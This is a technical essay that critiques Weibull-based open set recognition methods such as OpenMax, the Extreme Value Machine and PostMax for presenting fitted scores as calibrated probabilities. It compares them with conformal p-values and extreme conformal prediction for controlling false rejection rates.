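When the activation v is positive, "unknown" becomes more probable than the top class once W exceeds 0.56, regardless of the data. Above that threshold, increasing v makes "unknown" more probable, although a larger activation is normally evidence for the known class. With a thousand known classes and W = 0.7, the probability of "unknown" is 0.34 at v = 10 and 0.99 at v = 20. With ten known classes, the probability at v = 10 is 0.92.

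OpenMax's output also depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding the same number to every activation doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so ordinary training does not determine that number. The shift doesn't change Euclidean distances from the class means, because the means shift with the input. But OpenMax multiplies the activations, so its output does change. In the earlier toy case with activations (10, 6, 4, 1), the probability of "unknown" was 0.94. Subtracting 5 from every activation, including those behind the class means, lowers it to 0.73. Subtracting 12 lowers it to 0.08, and OpenMax accepts the input. W and the plain softmax probability of the top class (0.98) are the same in all three versions.

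In their experiments, Bendale and Boult apply the whole procedure to ten crops of each image, with separate means and curves for each crop, and average the ten outputs. Averaging may reduce noise, but it can't give the result a probabilistic meaning that the individual outputs lack.

### What the developers claim

Bendale and Boult write that OpenMax "estimates the probability of an input being from an unknown class". They also explain that an absolute threshold on the fitted score is hard to set because it "depends on the unknown unknowns", their term for classes nobody anticipated. Their tuning sample includes images from unknown classes, but they note that optimising the threshold over all possible unknowns "cannot be done experimentally". By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unknown depends on what the unknown inputs are like and how common they are, so tuning could at best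 make the output a reasonable probability for unknowns like those in the sample, in the same proportion.

Later work repeated the claim without the caution. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) trains the network on artificial images as an extra "unknown" class and describes the result as an "explicit probability estimation" of that class. This adds a model of the unknowns, so the output could be calibrated for inputs like the generated images, but real unknowns may not resemble those images.

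*The Extreme Value Machine* calls Ψ, its fitted score for belonging to a known class, a posterior probability, but its introduction describes the posterior in the presence of unknown classes as "a distribution that we cannot model". Its thresholds also suggest that Ψ is not the probability that an input belongs to a known class. If it were, rejecting inputs with Ψ below 0.5 would give the fewest errors, but for ImageNet the paper searches for a threshold between 0.05 and 0.3. For the letter data, it uses a formula that includes the number of classes in the test set, which a user would not normally know. The formula gives a threshold of 0 with no unknown classes and 0.07 with all eleven. This does not prove miscalibration, because the F-measure used there can favour a lower threshold than accuracy would.

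*COSTARR* (2025) describes PostMax's predictions as "transformed into a probability space", with one probability per sample. But if the generalized Pareto fit is accurate, half of the correctly classified training images get a value below 0.5, and a tenth get one below 0.1. For a stream of only such images, the average "probability" of belonging to the predicted class would be 0.5, when the correct value is 1.

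A detector can avoid the calibration question by using a score that isn't presented as a probability. *SmoothOperator* (2026) defines open set recognition with two separate outputs, class probabilities that assume the input is known and a score used to decide whether to accept it, which need not be a probability. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz, Boult and colleagues, 2025) divides the top activation by a measure of how far the features deviate from their class averages, and thresholds the result without converting it to a probability. It also drops the Weibull, mainly because a single outlier or mislabelled image can dominate the fit and tuning the settings takes a lot of computation.

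### A threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁸

In their meta-recognition study, Scheirer and colleagues test the null hypothesis that recognition failed, meaning that the top score is just another non-match. The cutoff for calling the top score an outlier is the test's level, δ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, which they call a confidence or "significance" level.

Taken literally, this test is so strict that the largest of 75 non-match scores in the tail would pass it by chance in fewer than one in a million failed recognitions. The ten datasets in the study contain between 36 and 508 failures each, about 2,450 in all, which is too few to verify such a rate. Even if 500 failures produced no false alarms, we could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

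The fit could not determine such a level either, even if the scores exactly followed a Weibull distribution with a known origin. When the fit uses 74 scores and the true probability that a non-match exceeds a given score is 1 in 100 million, the 95% range of the fitted probability runs from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 15 trillion.

The choice of 1 − 10⁻⁸ as the level suggests that the fitted scores are not calibrated probabilities. If they were, a level of 1 − 10⁻⁵ would still give a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand failures and would recognise more successes, so there would be little reason to prefer the stricter level. The fitted tails probably fall too quickly, so ordinary non-matches often get extreme values and only a very high cutoff excludes them. Scheirer and colleagues also plot error rates over a range of thresholds and suggest using these curves to tune the method. This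 tuning works whether or not δ is a true significance level.

### What held-out images can test

Testing whether W is an accurate percentile of the known tail requires no unknown images. In the earlier example with 50 held-out images from each of 1,000 classes, about 1,000 images should fall in the tail. If the curves are right, about 500 of these should have a W above 0.5, about 50 above 0.95 and about one above 0.999. Chance alone would usually keep the number above 0.95 between 37 and 64, so a count of 150 would clearly show that the curves are wrong. Errors in the individual fits widen this range somewhat. The number above 0.999 would usually be between 0 and 3, so even 50,000 images are a weak test of scores that high.

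Szatkownik and colleagues ran this kind of test on the nearest-neighbour distances in *PRIVET*. They plotted the share of held-out distances below each level against the fitted probability, with a band showing how far the points might stray by chance. They repeated the fit on ten random splits of each dataset, and the curves stayed close together except at the smallest probabilities. They describe the *PRIVET* score consistently with this test, as a measure of how improbable a generated sample's closeness to the training data would be if nothing had leaked, not of how probable a leak is.

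The corresponding claim for OpenMax would be that an image from a known class rarely lies this far from its class mean. The probability of lying at least this far away is a p-value, and some methods guarantee its error rate without assuming a Weibull tail.

The probability of "unknown" can be tested only with unknown images, and the result applies to the mixture of known and unknown images tested. A user with a sample of unknowns could fit a new curve that maps each score W to the observed share of unknowns at that score. If only the overall share of unknowns later changes, the user can correct the odds of "unknown" by the same factor at every score. For example, a drop from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11. If the kind of unknown changes, the user has to fit the curve again, but cannot tell from an image of an unanticipated class that this is necessary.

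### Measured calibration errors

To measure calibration, researchers usually group inputs by score and compare the average score in each group with how often the predicted event happened. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of inputs in each group.

A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies can have an ECE of zero. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that calibration error is also hard to estimate, because the true frequency at each score has to be inferred from the data. W poses a further problem because nearly all known inputs score exactly 0. In the example with 10% unknowns, W has an ECE of about 0.04 if the stretching factor is 3 and 0.10 if it is 1.24, the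 same as a detector that scores every input 0.

No one seems to have published a reliability diagram or calibration error for W itself, for the Extreme Value Machine or for PostMax. Researchers still use OpenMax and PostMax, for example as baselines in the 2026 experiments by van den Bergh and colleagues, but usually judge them by how well they classify and reject images.

The one relevant measurement is older and concerns the final output of OpenMax. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) trained networks on six classes of CIFAR-10 (small photographs) or SVHN (house numbers) and tested them on all ten. They compared OpenMax with a threshold on the highest softmax probability, and also tried temperature scaling, which divides all activations by one constant chosen on held-out training data. The table gives the expected calibration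 error (ECE) before and after temperature scaling.

| Data and network | Softmax threshold | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.346 → 0.230 | 0.335 → 0.197 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.357 → 0.269 | 0.369 → 0.268 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 0.373 → 0.275 | 0.334 → 0.151 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.220 → 0.204 | 0.224 → 0.218 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 0.229 → 0.178 | 0.231 → 0.209 |
| SVHN, EfficientNet | 0.207 → 0.197 | 0.209 → 0.193 |

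For ordinary ten-class classification without unknowns, the ECE was at most 0.070 before temperature scaling and at most 0.012 after it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that OpenMax improves accuracy but does not obviously improve calibration. This fits the results before scaling, where OpenMax is slightly better calibrated in two cases and slightly worse in four. After scaling, however, OpenMax is clearly better calibrated with EfficientNet on CIFAR-10.

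OpenMax has a worse Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, in all twelve comparisons. But Lyu and colleagues compute the probability of "unknown" for this score by multiplying 1 − pᵢ over the known classes. If six known classes each have a probability of 1/6, their probabilities already add up to 1, and "unknown" gets another 0.33, so these scores are hard to interpret.

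The ECE values depend heavily on the share of test images that come from unknown classes. Here that share was 40%, because four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were unknown. Suppose a classifier never rejects anything, is always 90% confident, and is right for 90% of known images. Its ECE is 0.36 with 40% unknowns and 0.09 with 10%. Values near 0.35 therefore mean that OpenMax was badly calibrated on this test, but we can't use them to predict its error where unknowns are rare.

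They also measure confidence in the predicted label rather than W, so they can't show whether the Weibull fit or the later steps are at fault. The same three researchers later wrote *MetaMax*, which has "Weibull Calibration" in its subtitle. It uses "calibration" to mean adjusting the network's scores with a fitted curve, and it evaluates the result by AUROC and F-measure, not by calibration error.

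## What does the Weibull step add if only the order of scores matters?

Researchers mostly judge open set methods by AUROC and similar measures, which depend only on how a score orders the inputs. Bisgin and colleagues note that none of the measures in their large comparison requires probabilities. A badly calibrated score can therefore do as well as a calibrated one, and a plain distance as well as a Weibull value computed from it.

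### One class, one ordering

For a single class, W(d) exceeds a level t exactly when

d > τ + λ(−log(1 − t))^(1/κ).

Because W never decreases as distance grows, every threshold on W is also a threshold on distance, and the fitted parameters only determine which distance it corresponds to. The fault detector of Li and colleagues rejects a sample when W exceeds a preset level, so within one cluster it makes the same decisions as a suitable distance cutoff. An ROC curve shows how many unknown inputs a method rejects, and how many known inputs it wrongly rejects, at every threshold. Distance and W give the same curve wherever W strictly increases.

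W stops increasing at both ends. Far from the class, 1 − W is so small that the computer rounds W to 1. This happens once ((d − τ)/λ)^κ passes about 37 in double precision, or about 17 in single precision. In double precision with κ = 2, all inputs more than about 6λ beyond τ are tied. With κ = 20, the ties begin at about 1.2λ. Known inputs almost never get that far if the fit is reasonable, so the ties hardly change the ROC curve for one class, but they prevent W from ranking very distant inputs against each other. Storing the logarithm of 1 − W avoids the problem.

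The ties at zero matter more. Suppose the distances of a class satisfy P(distance > r) = exp(−r²/2), unknown inputs have distances three times as large, and the Weibull curve starts at the distance that 2% of the class exceeds. With that distance as the cutoff, both scores reject 65% of the unknowns. But the AUROC is 0.90 for distance and only 0.82 for W, because W is 0 for the other 35% of unknowns and for 98% of the class. A method that uses W alone cannot separate these inputs, though OpenMax can still separate some of them by their activations.

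### The open space risk theorem

Bendale and Boult also give OpenMax a formal guarantee about "open space". *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines this as everything farther than some radius r from every training example of a known class, inside a large ball that contains all the data. For a method that only accepts or rejects, the open space risk is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. They prove that if a score is a non-negative weighted sum of suitable functions that decrease with distance from known data, a threshold can be chosen to keep this risk below any desired level. A second theorem extends the result to linearly transformed features.

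Bendale and Boult apply these two theorems in their proof for OpenMax. The only property of the Weibull they use is that its distribution function increases with distance. The proof would work equally well with d/(1 + d), or with any other increasing function that passes the rejection threshold at a finite distance. It therefore doesn't depend on extreme value theory or on the Weibull fitting the data well.

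The 2014 paper's Nearest Non-Outlier method does not use a Weibull. It scores a class by 1 − d/τ, up to a constant factor, where d is the input's distance from the class mean, and rejects the input if d exceeds τ for every class. All classes could share the same τ because the method first learned a linear transformation of the features that made distances more comparable across classes. In a test with 500 known and 500 unknown ImageNet classes, accuracy was almost 74% higher than for a nearest-mean classifier that cannot reject. Changing τ by 20% made little difference.

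The guarantee is also weak, because it covers only the existence of a threshold. Bendale and Boult warn that at the threshold with zero risk, the classifier may hardly generalise at all. In high dimensions, a small increase in the threshold can raise the risk from zero to nearly one. Around a single training example in 1,000 dimensions, accepting everything within 1.01r instead of r raises the risk from 0 to 0.99995, because almost all the volume of the larger ball lies near its surface. The theorem also concerns volume, so it does not determine how many unknown inputs fall in the accepted region.

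A threshold on W provides the guarantee with Euclidean distance. As Bendale and Boult note, it doesn't with cosine distance, because an input can point in the same direction as the class mean and still be arbitrarily far from it. The OpenMax versions that Bisgin and colleagues and van den Bergh and colleagues tested use cosine distance.

The proof also does not cover the full OpenMax output. It describes this output as a weighted monotonic transformation of the Weibull value, but the weights are activations, which vary with the input and can be negative. Suppose the top class has an activation of 100, all 999 others have −100, and the input is so far from every class mean that W is 1 for the top ten. With α = 10, the top class keeps 10. "Unknown" receives 90 from it and −360 from the classes at ranks two to nine, which totals −270. The top class then gets a probability of practically 1, and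 OpenMax accepts the input. Doubling all activations moves the input even farther away without changing the decision, so the accepted region is unbounded. A better Weibull fit could not prevent this, because W is already 1. If all activations are positive, "unknown" does get the highest probability for every sufficiently distant input.

### A compact class and a spread-out class

The fit does affect how a method compares distances from different classes. Suppose two equally common classes have two Gaussian features each, with standard deviation 1 in the compact class and 3 in the spread-out one. The distance from the class mean that 2% of members exceed is 2.8 in the compact class and 8.4 in the spread-out one. A single cutoff that rejects 2% of all known inputs would be 7.6, which would reject 4% of the spread-out class and practically none of the compact class. An unknown input could then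 lie 7 from the compact mean and still pass.

Fitting a Weibull to each class corrects for differences in scale between classes, but so does dividing each distance by its class's 98th percentile, or using the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of the class's training distances that are smaller. If two classes' distances differ only by a scale factor, all three scores are comparable across the two classes, apart from sampling error and ties.

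They differ when the tails have different shapes. In the next table, the compact class is unchanged, but the spread-out class has exponential distances with mean 3 and a 98th percentile of 11.7. The values of W assume a perfect fit to the largest 2% of distances, and the empirical column shows the typical result with 1,000 training images.

| Class and distance | Distance divided by 98th percentile | Empirical distribution function | W |
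|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, 2 | 0.72 | 0.865 | 0 |
| Spread-out, 9 | 0.77 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Compact, 3.64 | 1.30 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| Spread-out, 15.3 | 1.30 | 0.994 | 0.70 |
| Compact, 6 | 2.15 | 1 | 0.999999 |
| Spread-out, 30 | 2.56 | 1 | 0.998 |

This is the best case for the Weibull. Dividing by a percentile scores the two middle inputs as equally unusual, although the share of class members beyond the input is almost five times as large in the spread-out class as in the compact one. It also puts the last two inputs in the wrong order. The empirical function ranks the middle pair correctly but gives the last pair the same score, because no training image is that far out. W ranks both pairs by how rare such distances are in each input's own class.

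Sampling error removes part of this advantage. With 20 fitted distances, the 95% range of W is 0.81 to 0.99 for the compact class's middle input and 0.53 to 0.84 for the spread-out class's. The fraction of the 20 distances that are smaller than the input's is only slightly less precise, with a range of about 0.49 to 0.90 for the spread-out class's middle input. The Weibull also needs only three numbers per class, but storing 20 distances adds little for a method that already stores a 1,000-entry mean for each class.

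Simple scalings have problems with small classes too. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) estimates rejection thresholds from per-class quantiles of held-out scores. It warns that these quantiles are noisy for classes with fewer than about 50 held-out examples, and that the resulting threshold can be too small. A Weibull fit has the same problem, since the most distant 2% of 50 images is a single image.

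Comparing classes by rarity may also not be the best choice. It makes each class lose the same share of its members, which may be fair but is not always efficient. If unknown inputs are spread evenly over the feature space, the best boundaries follow a line of equal density around the known classes. For the two Gaussian classes, these boundaries reject a share of the spread-out class nine times as large as the share they reject of the compact one. The best comparison depends on the unknown inputs, and the fit contains no information about them.

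### Distance combined with activations

OpenMax multiplies activations by weights computed from W, so the value of W matters, not just its order. This changes little in the simplest case, the earlier example with one positive activation and the rest zero. There, "unknown" scores higher than the top class once W exceeds 0.56. If the Weibull accurately fits the 20 largest of 1,000 distances, W reaches 0.56 at the distance that 0.9% of the class exceeds. The "unknown" entry therefore just rejects inputs beyond a fixed distance for each class.

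With several large activations, the shape of the curve can change the decision. In the earlier toy case, with activations (10, 6, 4, 1) and distances of 8 and 9 from the top two class means, the probability of "unknown" was 0.94 with the Weibull. Replacing the Weibull with a straight line from 0 at distance 5 to 1 at distance 9 gives 0.81, so OpenMax still rejects the input. If the line reaches 1 only at distance 13, the probability falls to 0.02 and OpenMax accepts the input.

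The Weibull function has to rise at about the right distance. That distance depends on the activations and on the unknown inputs, so extreme value theory does not determine it. Users find it by tuning the tail size, α and sometimes a distance multiplier. A straight line between two percentiles would have similar settings to tune.

### OpenMax and MetaMax against softmax

Bendale and Boult report that in their ImageNet test of 80,000 images, OpenMax correctly classified or rejected 3,450 more images than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the test set. The gain over the original network, which never rejects images, was 9,847 images, or 12.3%.

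This is good evidence that OpenMax helped on that test, but it shows little about what the Weibull contributed, because OpenMax also adds class means, distances and an "unknown" output. The choice of test images also matters, since rejecting another 23% of the 15,000 fooling images would account for the whole gain over thresholded softmax.

*MetaMax* fits its Weibull curves to the activations of non-matching classes and reports further gains. The table shows its F-measures with DenseNet, a common image network.

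| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

With two other networks, MetaMax also beat OpenMax on all four datasets, and its lead across all twelve comparisons ranged from 0.024 to 0.066. But both methods fit a Weibull with the same LibMR function, so the difference must come from what they fit it to and how they use the result. The large gap to softmax is also hard to interpret. The softmax ROC curve for the unknown class lies on the diagonal, so the baseline apparently rejected unknown inputs no better than chance.

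### Better training and simpler scores

Against a stronger baseline, OpenMax's advantage is small and inconsistent. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) lists published AUROC values for OpenMax and the maximum softmax probability on the same small network. OpenMax was ahead by 1.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and behind by 0.9 on a test with four known CIFAR-10 classes and 50 unknown classes. On the other four tests, it ranged from 0.1 points behind to 0.8 points ahead.

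Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger image augmentation and a better learning-rate schedule. The published baseline had been trained for only 30 passes over the data. With the improved training, softmax rose from 67.7 to 90.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 57.7 to 82.7 on TinyImageNet. Using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability raised these values to 93.6 and 83.0. They did not run OpenMax on the improved networks, so it might still help there. But better training can improve results far more than OpenMax did in the original comparison.

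Boult, who helped develop both OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine, and Scheirer, who worked on the latter, have since come to a similar view. *COSTARR*, which they co-wrote, says that neither method was much better than a good closed-set classifier in experiments. It cites Vaze and colleagues for this instead of retesting the methods.

The verdict seems slightly too harsh on OpenMax. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared several scores on the same ResNet-50 networks, with standard training on three selections of ImageNet classes. In P1 the unknown classes are very different from the known ones, while P2 and P3 are harder. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

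| Score | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95.3 | 80.1 | 86.4 |
| OpenMax | 98.7 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Maximum logit | 98.5 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| GHOST | 99.1 | 88.9 | 88.6 |

OpenMax improved on softmax by more than three points in P1 and P2. In P3 it gained nothing, perhaps because tuning had selected α = 2, which reduces the top class's activation by at most half and leaves the others unchanged. The maximum logit, which requires no fitting, was almost as good as OpenMax in P1 and better in P2 and P3. On two small CIFAR tests, OpenMax again scored between softmax and the maximum logit.

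The success of GHOST and *COSTARR* suggests that information about each class is useful even without a Weibull. *COSTARR* compares an input with its predicted class by cosine similarity, using both the features and their products with the classifier's weights. It rescales the similarity to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the rescaled largest activation. For one ImageNet class, the average largest activation was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the most confident unknown ones, which makes them hard to separate by activation alone. The average *COSTARR* scores were 0.65 and 0.37. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier methods, including PostMax, on five networks.

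### The missing ablation

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the Weibull. GHOST, for example, drops the Weibull but also changes how distance is measured and combined with the activations. An ablation would replace the Weibull with another increasing function and change nothing else. No one seems to have published such an ablation for OpenMax or the Extreme Value Machine.

The closest test is an older one on face scores by Scheirer and colleagues, which changed only the fitted distribution. The Weibull did better than the generalized extreme value distribution. Because the method fits a new curve to each probe, the choice of family can change how it ranks different probes, so the result is evidence that the family can matter. But both candidates were extreme value fits, and the test did not include a simple alternative, such as dividing the gap between the top score and its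 runners-up by the spread of the runners-up.

The experiment would take little work for OpenMax, since van den Bergh and colleagues have published code that includes the method. One could keep the network, class means and distances, and replace W with the empirical distribution function, the ratio of the distance to a class percentile, or a straight line between two percentiles. Each version, including the original, should get the same amount of tuning on the same held-out images. If they all perform alike, OpenMax's results don't depend on anything specific to extreme value theory.

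The Weibull fit has the best chance of beating the empirical distribution function when a user can tolerate wrongly rejecting fewer than one in a thousand known inputs. With 1,000 training distances per class, the empirical function cannot set a threshold that strict, but a fitted tail can extrapolate to one. At a rejection rate of one in 10,000, the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet validation set would produce only about five errors, so testing this range would require a larger set.

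## Which methods control the error rate without assuming a Weibull tail?

Someone who only wants to limit how often a detector rejects known inputs doesn't need a fitted curve. Conformal p-values do this by ranking a new input among held-out known examples. The user first fixes a score that is larger for less typical inputs, such as the distance from the mean of the predicted class, and computes it for m held-out examples of known classes. The user then scores the new input in the same way and calculates

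p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large)/(m + 1).

The detector rejects the input if p is at most a chosen level α. If three of 99 held-out images lie at least as far from the class mean as the new input, p is 4/100, so the detector rejects the input at the 5% level but not the 1% level.

The probability that a known input has p ≤ α is guaranteed to be at most α. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives a short proof. If the new input is exchangeable with the held-out examples, its score is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks. Since p is this rank, counted from the top, divided by m + 1, it is at most α with probability at most α. Ties can only make p larger. The proof holds for any m and any distribution of scores, so it doesn't need a limit theorem or a large sample.

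The score can even be the Weibull value W. A poor fit does not affect the guarantee, which depends only on the ranks of the scores. But the fit must not use the held-out examples. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, stress that the scoring rule must stay fixed while it scores the held-out and new data. Bisgin and colleagues used their validation images to choose OpenMax's tail size and distance multiplier, so valid p-values would require another set of images.

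### One calibration set

The guarantee holds on average over the held-out sets a user might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that this may not satisfy someone who has only one such set and uses it for every future input. They show that, for independent examples and a continuous score, the false rejection rate across held-out sets exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (m + 1)α rounded down. The table shows the practical effect.

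| Held-out examples | Level α | Average false rejection rate | 95% range across held-out sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 3.9% | 0.5% to 11% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A user can guard against an unlucky held-out set by rejecting fewer inputs. With 1,000 held-out examples, the ordinary rule at the 1% level rejects an input if no more than nine held-out scores equal or exceed its score. Lowering that limit to five keeps the true error rate below 1% for more than 90% of held-out sets.

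Bates and colleagues also correct the p-values so that, with a chosen probability over the draw of the held-out set, they are valid at all levels at once. With 1,000 held-out examples and a probability of 90%, one of their corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

### When new inputs differ from the held-out ones

Exchangeability fails if the new inputs come from a different source than the held-out ones. Araz and Spannowsky measured this failure in simulated particle collisions. They calibrated their detector on ordinary collisions from mass ranges next to the one they searched for signs of a new particle. At a nominal level of 5%, it falsely flagged 8.7% of ordinary collisions. The rate was the same with 100 calibration examples as with 380,000, because more data from the wrong distribution can't correct the mismatch.

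They then gave more weight to the calibration scores that were more common in the new range, which brought the rate back to 5.0%. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two ranges apart by score, without knowing which collisions contained the new particle. In open set recognition, a sample of unlabelled new inputs would also contain some unknowns, but the correction can still work. When up to 20% of the unlabelled collisions contained the particle, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, because those collisions mostly had high scores and so made the test stricter.

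The correction causes some missed detections. When such collisions made up 1% of the sample, their median p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.087. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that weighting cannot help where the new inputs fall outside the range of the calibration data.

### The smallest possible p-value

An input that lies farther out than all m held-out examples has p = 1/(m + 1). With 50 held-out images in a class, p is never below 1/51, or about 2%, so the detector cannot reject any input at the 1% level. That level requires at least 99 images, and a level of one in 10,000 requires 9,999. The usual standard for a discovery in particle physics is a p of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Araz and Spannowsky calculate that a single event would need about three million calibration examples to reach it. The meta-recognition threshold implies a level of 10⁻⁸, which would require about 100 million.

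Pooling held-out images from all classes lowers the smallest possible p-value. With 50 images from each of 1,000 classes, it is 1/50,001. The guarantee then covers known inputs as a whole, but not each class separately. If a class supplies 0.1% of the inputs, all of them could be wrongly rejected without pushing the overall error rate above 1%. This is less likely when scores are comparable across classes, and a separate Weibull fit or percentile for each class can help make them so.

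Smoothing the held-out scores with a kernel density estimate also gives smaller p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues include this option in their software but warn that smoothing removes the finite-sample guarantee.

### Extrapolating past the largest held-out score

Extreme value theory can provide a cutoff at levels that ranks cannot reach. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, combine it with conformal methods to predict a range for a numerical outcome. When α is below 1/(m + 1), the ordinary conformal range is infinitely wide. They instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the k largest held-out scores, measured from a threshold u just below them. For a detector, the same calculation puts the cutoff at

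c = u + (s/ξ)·[(k/(mα))^ξ − 1],

where ξ and s are the fitted shape and scale. If the fit is right, a known input exceeds c with probability α.

The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose the tail is the 50 largest of 1,000 held-out distances, the mean exceedance is 1, and the target is one false rejection in 10,000. If ξ is zero, the cutoff is 6.2 above the threshold. But with 50 exceedances the standard error of ξ is 0.14, so values from −0.28 to 0.28 are plausible, and over that range the cutoff varies from 3.8 to 12.1 above the threshold.

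Pasche and colleagues therefore set the cutoff at the upper end of a confidence interval instead of at the estimate itself. The interval is for the score that a known input exceeds with probability α/2, and it misses the true value with probability at most α/2. A known input can exceed the cutoff only if the interval is too low or the input exceeds the true value, and these two probabilities add up to at most α. The argument is sound, but when α is 0.0001 it requires an interval that is right 99.995% of the time, and the usual ways of computing intervals are approximate.

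In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples and target error rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the plain estimate of the cutoff was often too low when samples were small and targets were strict. The cautious limit, calculated by profile likelihood, nearly always met the target on average, but it was often stricter than necessary, especially for light tails. At the strictest target with 1,000 examples, the calculation failed numerically in 85% of runs. For such cases, the paper recommends a bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the data.

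They also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. The cautious limits met every target, while the ordinary conformal limits were too low at some fairly strict levels and infinite at the strictest. But at a target of one day in 10,000, only 1.4 exceedances were expected in 38 years. If days were independent, limits exceeded twice as often as intended would still have a 23% chance of at most one exceedance in that time, so the river data are encouraging but can't confirm the strictest level.

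No method can guarantee such a cutoff from the data alone. Suppose one known image in 5,000 has an enormous distance. A sample of 1,000 held-out images has an 82% chance of containing none of these images, and the other distances give no sign that they exist. A cutoff based on that sample and meant to reject one known image in 10,000 then rejects at least twice as many. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no finite-sample guarantee and say that none is possible without further assumptions about the distribution.

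Engelke and colleagues make the same point about extrapolation in general, describing the coverage of extreme conformal prediction as asymptotic and dependent on certain assumptions. They report finite-sample bounds for some related tasks, such as classifying extreme inputs, but these bounds assume a particular tail structure and depend on the number of extreme examples rather than the full sample size.

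The assumptions are still weaker than OpenMax's. The score distribution must lie in a domain of attraction and the fitted tail must start far enough out, but the data determine whether the tail is bounded, exponential or heavy. The user also needs the fit only for error levels that the ranks cannot reach.

### Leaving out one training point at a time

Vignotto and Engelke control false rejections without setting data aside. They object that the Extreme Value Machine has no procedure for this. For their GPD classifier, they treat each training point in turn as new and compute its two test statistics, the estimate of ξ and the radius around the point, from the other training points. They choose each threshold so that a fraction α/2 of the training points exceed it, which means the two tests together reject at most a fraction α of them.

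This is close to a conformal method, but not an exact match, because each training point is compared with n − 1 others and a new input with n. The difference is small in a large sample. Hennhöfer and colleagues also note that leave-one-out methods have weaker guarantees than methods with a separate calibration set. The GEV classifier instead takes its threshold from the fitted distribution, so its false rejection rate is accurate only if the fit is accurate. Setting the threshold by ranking the same nearest-neighbour distances would avoid this dependence.

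Leaving a point out of the list of neighbours does not protect against overfitted features, because the network's weights still depend on that point. In the earlier example, where training distances were 20% too short, a threshold that 5% of training images exceed would reject about 15% of new images, and leaving each image out of its own class mean would hardly change this. Vignotto and Engelke's experiments avoided the problem because they used fixed tables of features. With a deep network, avoiding it would require held-out images or cross-fitting.

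### How many unknowns the detector catches

Controlling false rejections does not guarantee that a detector will catch many unknown inputs. A random score that is independent of the input gives valid p-values, but at the 5% level it rejects 5% of known inputs and only 5% of unknown ones. In the earlier example with stretched distances, a cutoff with a 1% false rejection rate caught 60% of one kind of unknown but only 5% of another.

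A user with a batch of inputs can instead control the share of known inputs among those rejected. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of N inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/N, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of known inputs among the rejections is at most q, averaged over held-out sets. This requires the known inputs to be independent, but it doesn't require an estimate of how common unknowns are. The guarantee covers the batch and does not give the probability that any single input is unknown.

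The lower limit on p-values also affects this procedure. With 1,000 held-out examples, 1,000 new inputs and q = 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which is larger than kq/N for every k below ten. The procedure therefore rejects either no inputs or at least ten. Even an input that lies beyond every held-out example is rejected only if at least nine others are too.

Bates and colleagues applied a refined version of the procedure to seven datasets, using the same type of detector, an isolation forest, and a target of q = 20%. Outliers made up 10% of each test set. The last column shows results with their corrected p-values, which are designed to be valid for 90% of held-out sets.

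| Dataset | Outliers caught, ordinary p-values | Outliers caught, corrected p-values |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 1% | 1% |
| Mammography | 18% | 6% |
| Digits | 42% | 10% |
| Credit card | 68% | 61% |
| KDDCup99 | 75% | 68% |
| Shuttle | 98% | 98% |

With ordinary p-values, the average share of false rejections was at most about 20% on every dataset, so the error control worked whether the detector caught nearly everything or nothing.

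A guarantee about unknowns requires an assumption about how they arise. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) allows "new label" as an answer and divides the permitted error between choosing among known labels, testing whether the label is an old one, and testing whether it is new. One version of the last test counts the labels that occur exactly once in the data, since many such labels suggest that new ones will appear. This makes sense if old and new classes come from the same random sampling. But ImageNet's curators collected hundreds of images for every class, so no label occurs just once, and the count would wrongly suggest that new classes almost never appear.
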